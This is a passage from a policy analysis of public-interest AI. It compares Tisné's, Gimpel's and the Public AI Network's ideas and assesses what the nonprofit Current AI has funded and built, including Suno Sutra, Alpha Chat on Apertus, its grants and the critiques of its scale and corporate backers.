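Gimpel recommends that governments fund AI as they fund digital public infrastructure, by paying for reusable building blocks that work together instead of single products. The comparison suits data better than models. A payment system becomes more useful to a shop as more shoppers join it, so a country gains from having one system that everybody can use. Two clinics gain much more from recording a relapse in the same way than from using the same AI model, because researchers can then combine their records.

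### Public AI asks who is in control

A central question for supporters of Public AI is who decides what to build next, which an open licence doesn't determine. The Public AI Network, a group of researchers and campaigners, argues in its white paper *Public AI* that the costs of computing, data and compliance are concentrating power. It wants everyone to have access to important AI capabilities, developers to answer to the public, and public goods to remain public permanently so that people who build on them don't lose access later.

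Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, published another white paper in 2025 with Open Future, a European think tank. In it, they ask whether an AI system is open and accessible, whether it serves a public purpose, and whether the public controls it. Open Future is a member of the Alliance and planned in 2025 to define public AI in a way that fits the Alliance's standard.

Public AI differs from the other ideas because it requires public control. Suppose a company builds a good model for reading mammograms and publishes its weights, code and training data. The model could become a digital public good, and Tisné would probably accept it as public-interest AI if it helped patients and if outsiders could check it. But it wouldn't meet the requirement for public control, because the company alone would decide whether to update or drop it. Apertus, a fully open model from Swiss public institutions,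 comes closer to meeting that requirement.

Gimpel is closer to Public AI than Tisné on this point. She wrote that if public funding builds a company, the public should hold a controlling share. Tisné asks for less, which makes it easier for him to work with companies. But in the mammogram example, if the company lost interest, hospitals would have to find someone else to maintain the model, which the open licence would at least allow.

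Public control also has risks, because a new government can cut a project's funding or use the project for surveillance. Speakers at the Alliance's meeting in November 2026 discussed what happens to government-run digital public goods when "political realities change". An independent public body with long-term funding would be safer than a ministry, though harder for voters to influence.

### Criteria for the public interest

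In 2023, Theresa Züger and Hadi Asghari proposed criteria for public-interest AI, covering how people make decisions as well as who owns the result. As Stinckwich and colleagues summarise the criteria, developers should justify the system publicly, treat people's interests equally, and deliberate with the communities it affects. Züger and Asghari also ask for technical safeguards and openness to outside checks.

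The hospitals in the cancer example could meet all of these criteria without publishing any patient's record. They would explain why the task needs AI, test whether the model works for women of different ethnic backgrounds, involve patients in deciding how to use the records, protect the data, and let independent researchers examine the system under supervision. These criteria suit Tisné's programme better than the Alliance's test does. They also offer a way for society to "remain in control", which his Paris statement doesn't explain how to do.

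Ulrike Klinger and Philipp Hacker warn that "public interest AI" may become a marketing label. For example, a company could release one small open model for a charity, advertise its commitment to the public interest, and run the rest of its business as before. Stinckwich and colleagues also warn of "participation-washing", in which the people a system affects are consulted but still have no part in the important decisions.

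Tisné's preference for judging AI by its outcomes offers some protection, but it may take years to learn whether a cancer model, for example, has helped patients live longer. Funders can ask much earlier for a written justification, test results, and evidence that patients' objections changed the design.

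## What has Current AI built, and does it bear the idea out?

Tisné founded Current AI to put his programme into practice, so its record is the most direct test of his idea so far. It started in February 2025 but had no chief executive until January 2026, and it built nearly everything after that appointment.

### Launch and backers

Seven "core partners" backed Current AI at its launch on 11 February 2025: the French government, Tisné's AI Collaborative, Google, Salesforce, and the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations. The MacArthur Foundation's launch release lists eight more governments as partners: Chile, Finland, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. They promised support, though not necessarily money. Other "supporters" included Hugging Face, the grocery-delivery company Instacart and the Japanese start-up Sakana AI. Kahn took this label to mean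 that they had committed less.

Current AI planned to spend the money on openness, accountability and local datasets in fields such as health care, education and media. Lomas reported in *Google-backed public interest AI partnership launches with $400M+ for open ecosystem building* that Tisné wanted to guide public financing towards problems such as cancer and long COVID.

Two days before the launch, ten technology executives and investors had published an open letter calling for "new global public goods in AI". They included LinkedIn's cofounder Reid Hoffman, Hugging Face's Clement Delangue, Mistral's Arthur Mensch, and Fidji Simo, who ran Instacart and sat on OpenAI's board. According to Kahn (2025), in *LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman, Hugging Face CEO Clement Delangue sign open letter*, they wanted:

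- high-value datasets that researchers and start-ups could use without violating anyone's privacy
- incentives to develop smaller, open models that do less environmental damage
- open-source AI that is safer, more transparent and easier to get
- research on how AI affects people in education, health care and home care.

These closely match Tisné's priorities, though the letter didn't specify what the datasets would contain. Some signatories stood to gain, since Hugging Face hosts open models and Mistral makes them. Their support shows that part of the industry liked the plan, but it is little evidence of what patients or teachers wanted.

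### Pledged, received and spent

Accounts of Current AI's finances mix dollars and euros. The $400 million is the total, and the €100 million that some accounts mention is France's share alone, a little over a quarter of it. They also differ on the target. Lomas wrote that Current AI planned to raise $2.5 billion more, but the MacArthur Foundation, a founding funder, gives $2.5 billion as the total for the five years.

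- Pledged: about $400 million at the launch. In July 2026 The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind is building AI's 'public option'* still put commitments at over $400 million, so they don't seem to have grown much.
- Received: unclear. Kahn called the $400 million an endowment, which suggests money in the bank, but Lomas called it pledges. Neither they nor The Next Web give a total for what has arrived.
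- Spent: $3.2 million in first grants, less than 1% of the pledges. Staff and products cost money too, but these accounts give no figure for them.

To reach its target by early 2030, Current AI needs about $2.1 billion more.

### Who runs it

Current AI (2025) announced an interim committee in May 2025 and advertised for a first chief executive in July. Ayah Bdeir took the job the following January. She is an engineer from Beirut who founded the education-hardware company littleBits and later ran Mozilla's AI strategy. Tisné chairs the board.

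Bdeir says Current AI is building a "public option" for AI. The phrase comes from American debates about health insurance, where it means a government plan that competes with private ones. She told TechCrunch that the alternative should be "like the World Wide Web, available to anyone, for free". In Delhi in February 2026, she said Current AI wanted to build a complete public stack, and that it had to match the dominant companies' scale and ambition to be a real alternative (transcript in Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI*, 2026).

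Tisné asks for less. He also wants an open stack, but he would accept foreign suppliers for some layers and puts scarce data ahead of a rival to ChatGPT. Unlike a public option, which needs users, his programme could succeed even if nobody used Current AI's own products, provided hospitals got a better cancer model from any supplier.

### A device that works offline

Current AI's first product was Suno Sutra, a handheld device that answers spoken questions without an internet connection. It built the prototype in five or six weeks with Bhashini, the Indian government's language-technology division, and showed it at the Delhi summit. The device handles 22 Indian languages. Its main application is for people with impaired sight, who can photograph what is in front of them and ask about it in, say, Hindi. The device then:

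1. turns the speech into Hindi text
2. translates the text into English
3. gives the English question and the photo to a language model
4. translates the answer into Hindi and reads it aloud.

In the demonstration, an engineer asked in English what was on a table, and the device correctly named three brands of chocolate bar. Bhashini had shrunk the models to fit by storing their weights less precisely. One of its managers said this had not reduced accuracy, but he gave no figures.

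The design suits a farmer with no signal, or a patient who doesn't want a company to store her questions. But the language model works in English, so a mistranslated question can get a useless answer. Even a perfect translation may not help if the model learned from wrong labels. On a panel at the same event, the Indian official Abhishek Singh described a film about a young woman in Jharkhand who labels images for an American firm. She refuses to label a worm as a pest because she knows it eats only dying leaves, and her manager tells her off. A device whose model learned from the manager's labels would tell Hindi-speaking farmers to kill a harmless worm.

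Suno Sutra supports Tisné's view that local data comes first, but Bhashini had already collected that data. Bhashini had sent translators into the field to gather language data that didn't exist in digital form, and had recently digitised Bheeli, a tribal language with no script. Its own online system answers about 15 million requests a day.

The device is still a platform for developers. The Tribune's *Digital India BHASHINI Division, Current AI and Kalpa Impact launch VYOMA innovation challenge* reported in June 2026 that 20 teams would receive kits to build applications for it, with prizes of up to 8 million rupees and a chance of adoption by government departments. The prototype runs on an Nvidia processor, although its lead engineer said other chips would work.

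### Grants and the Gap Map

In June 2026 Current AI gave its $3.2 million in grants to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. The projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous communities' data inside their territory, and tools for auditing AI systems.

These grants come closest to what Tisné asked for, because some of the money pays for new data. Getting consent is the hard part. Bdeir points out that missionaries' Bible translations became training data for some Indigenous languages before the communities had agreed to anything. She admits that none of the grantees has fully worked out who owns the data.

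At about the same time, Current AI published its Open Source AI Gap Map, an index of existing open components. The first version, 0.1, describes 421 products from 228 organisations. According to the developer Willison (2026), in *Open Source AI Gap Map*, these comprise 266 software tools and libraries, 85 models, 50 datasets and 20 hardware projects. Another 24,400 items will have no score until somebody researches them. Anyone can reuse the underlying files.

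The map could help with the neglected software that worries Tisné, because a funder could use it to look for a program that hospitals need and check who maintains it. Somebody would still have to pay the maintainer. The small number of datasets fits his view that data is scarce, but that number also depends on which products the researchers described first.

### Alpha Chat and Apertus

Current AI launched Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot, in Geneva in July 2026. Ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and MIT Media Lab, supplied parts such as the model, safety tools and computing power, and assembled them in seven weeks. The project is called AI Potluck, after a meal to which every guest brings a dish. Alpha Chat is the first stage of a 12-month effort to make an easy-to-use product entirely from open-source components.

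Current AI's chatbot runs on Apertus, a model that the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich developed with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. According to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*, Current AI chose it after an independent evaluation of open-weight models for provenance, openness, governance and ability in many languages. Apertus is fully open, so outsiders can inspect its training data as well as its weights. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and EPFL's *Apertus* recommends the smaller one for individual use.

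Those criteria don't include general ability. A leading Chinese open-weight model would probably answer more questions correctly, but Current AI would then depend on a Chinese company for the next version. By choosing Apertus, it acted on Tisné's view that the gap with the frontier doesn't matter much for most public uses. It isn't clear whether users agree, because neither EPFL nor The Next Web reports how many people use Alpha Chat or how well it performs in tests. By the end of October 2026, the project had used the slogan "Your language. Your data. Your rules." to announce version 0.2 in AI Potluck's *Make AI Yours*.

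The chatbot does differ from commercial products in its design. It isn't built to pose as a person or prolong conversations. Users can see how much time they have spent, how much energy they have used, and which tools the chatbot is using, and they can delete all their data with one click.

The project's website, AI Potluck's *AI built and owned by the public*, overstates what the arrangement delivers. Anyone can copy the components, but Current AI and its partners operate the service and decide what to change. Alpha Chat is also a general-purpose chatbot, whereas Tisné told Kahn he wanted small models for specific uses. Seven weeks was enough to show that the open components exist and fit together, but keeping a free service running for years is a different and more expensive job.

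### The Sakana agreement

Current AI has also agreed to build an open stack with Sakana AI for the Japanese language and for communities in the Global South that large models serve badly. This is a case of countries sharing components, but Sakana isn't independent of the US or China. Google invested in Sakana in January 2026 and in return gets help promoting its Gemini chatbot in Japan, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Invests in Sakana AI to Boost Gemini's Presence in Japan* (2026). Sakana built its Japanese model, Namazu, by adapting Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

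Tisné could reasonably defend Namazu as an example of his method, since Sakana took a free model and added local data. But if the shared stack also starts from Kimi, it will depend on a Chinese supplier, which Current AI avoided with Alpha Chat by choosing Apertus.

### Has it opened any valuable data?

None of these products and grants has opened a large, sensitive dataset of the kind Tisné talks about most. Hospitals still have no shared cancer database from Current AI and no data steward to manage one. The African-language datasets are valuable but less sensitive than medical records, and the tools in the Amazon protect data by keeping it where it is.

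Tisné knows this part is hard. Chairing the panel in Delhi, he said success depends on combining open-source components with more controlled data governance. Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for the Paris summit, agreed and gave the example of health records. She said patients want to keep their records private but also want to help others with the same illness. Like Tisné, she would let a trusted institution control access.

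Current AI has had a chief executive for less than a year, and agreements with hospitals take longer to reach than a chatbot takes to build. Language data was a sensible place to start. But the launch release also named health care as a focus, and Tisné's main argument for building public AI is that data is missing. So far Current AI has shown that partners can assemble open components quickly, but not that it can obtain health data, which more people doubted.

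### Too small?

Lomas called Current AI's budget "small beer". President Macron had just announced about $112 billion of private investment in AI, about 280 times the initiative's pledges. Current AI's backers replied that they weren't trying to buy computing power, so modest sums could still achieve something.

When asked whether $3.2 million could make a difference, Bdeir answered, "Scale is not always the measure." A few months earlier, she had said that Current AI must match the dominant companies' scale. Her later answer is right about the grants, because a few million dollars can pay for recordings that no company would collect, but a free chatbot meant for everyone would need scale. The slow pace of spending is a better complaint than the size of the fund, since Current AI took 16 months to award less than 1% of what its backers had pledged.

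### Google's and Salesforce's money

Google's Gemini competes with any public option, and Google could train it on the open datasets that Current AI pays for. Bdeir says the backers are "not investors, they're funders", meaning that they don't expect a financial return, but donors can still have influence. If a grantee's audit found that Gemini treats job applicants unfairly, Current AI would have to publicise a fault in a core partner's product while still trying to raise $2.1 billion.

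French and philanthropic money makes Current AI less dependent on companies, but outsiders can't tell how much less because the launch release doesn't give each backer's share. Current AI could reduce worries about this dependence by publishing the shares and letting a panel with no funders on it choose the audits.

### Birhane's critique

The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, who studies AI accountability, spoke on a panel about public-interest AI at the Paris summit. She wrote afterwards, in *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, that the summit had made some progress but had overlooked the concentration of corporate power, state surveillance and the military race in AI. She objects to projects that give the public more AI, or give companies better data, without shifting power. She argues that large technology companies can benefit hugely from high-quality health data without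 the public benefiting at all.

This is a serious problem for Tisné's programme. If hospitals opened their cancer records, the company with the most chips and engineers might build the best model and sell it back to them. The shared data would then strengthen the firms he wants countries to depend on less.

Others noticed the same gap at the summit. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* described politicians who praised public-interest AI and then attacked regulation. Digital Journal reported an assessment by Mozilla's Nabiha Syed that concentration stayed in the background, but that Current AI was one of the summit's more progressive results. In *Paris AI Action Summit*, Mozilla's chair, Baker, saw progress and "more work to do". Mozilla later contributed to Alpha Chat, so it isn't a neutral judge.

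Birhane's charge is too broad if she means that nobody at the summit raised the issue of concentration. The organisers listed it as one of three problems in their text on public-interest AI, and Tisné warned Kahn that AI could concentrate power in a few firms. But Current AI's money alone won't stop a large company from making the most of open data.

Her proposals overlap with Current AI's work more than her criticism suggests. She wants independent audits, public records of government contracts, stronger unions and legal action, as well as data that serves the public and technology that communities build for themselves, such as Māori language tools. The grants for audits and for the Amazon fit these proposals much better than Alpha Chat does.

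In Delhi, Tisné asked whether communities that share their data should get something in return. An ordinary open licence can't guarantee that, because it gives Google the same rights as a village school. A data steward could let universities study cancer records for free and require companies either to pay or to offer any model they build from the records cheaply to the hospitals that supplied them.
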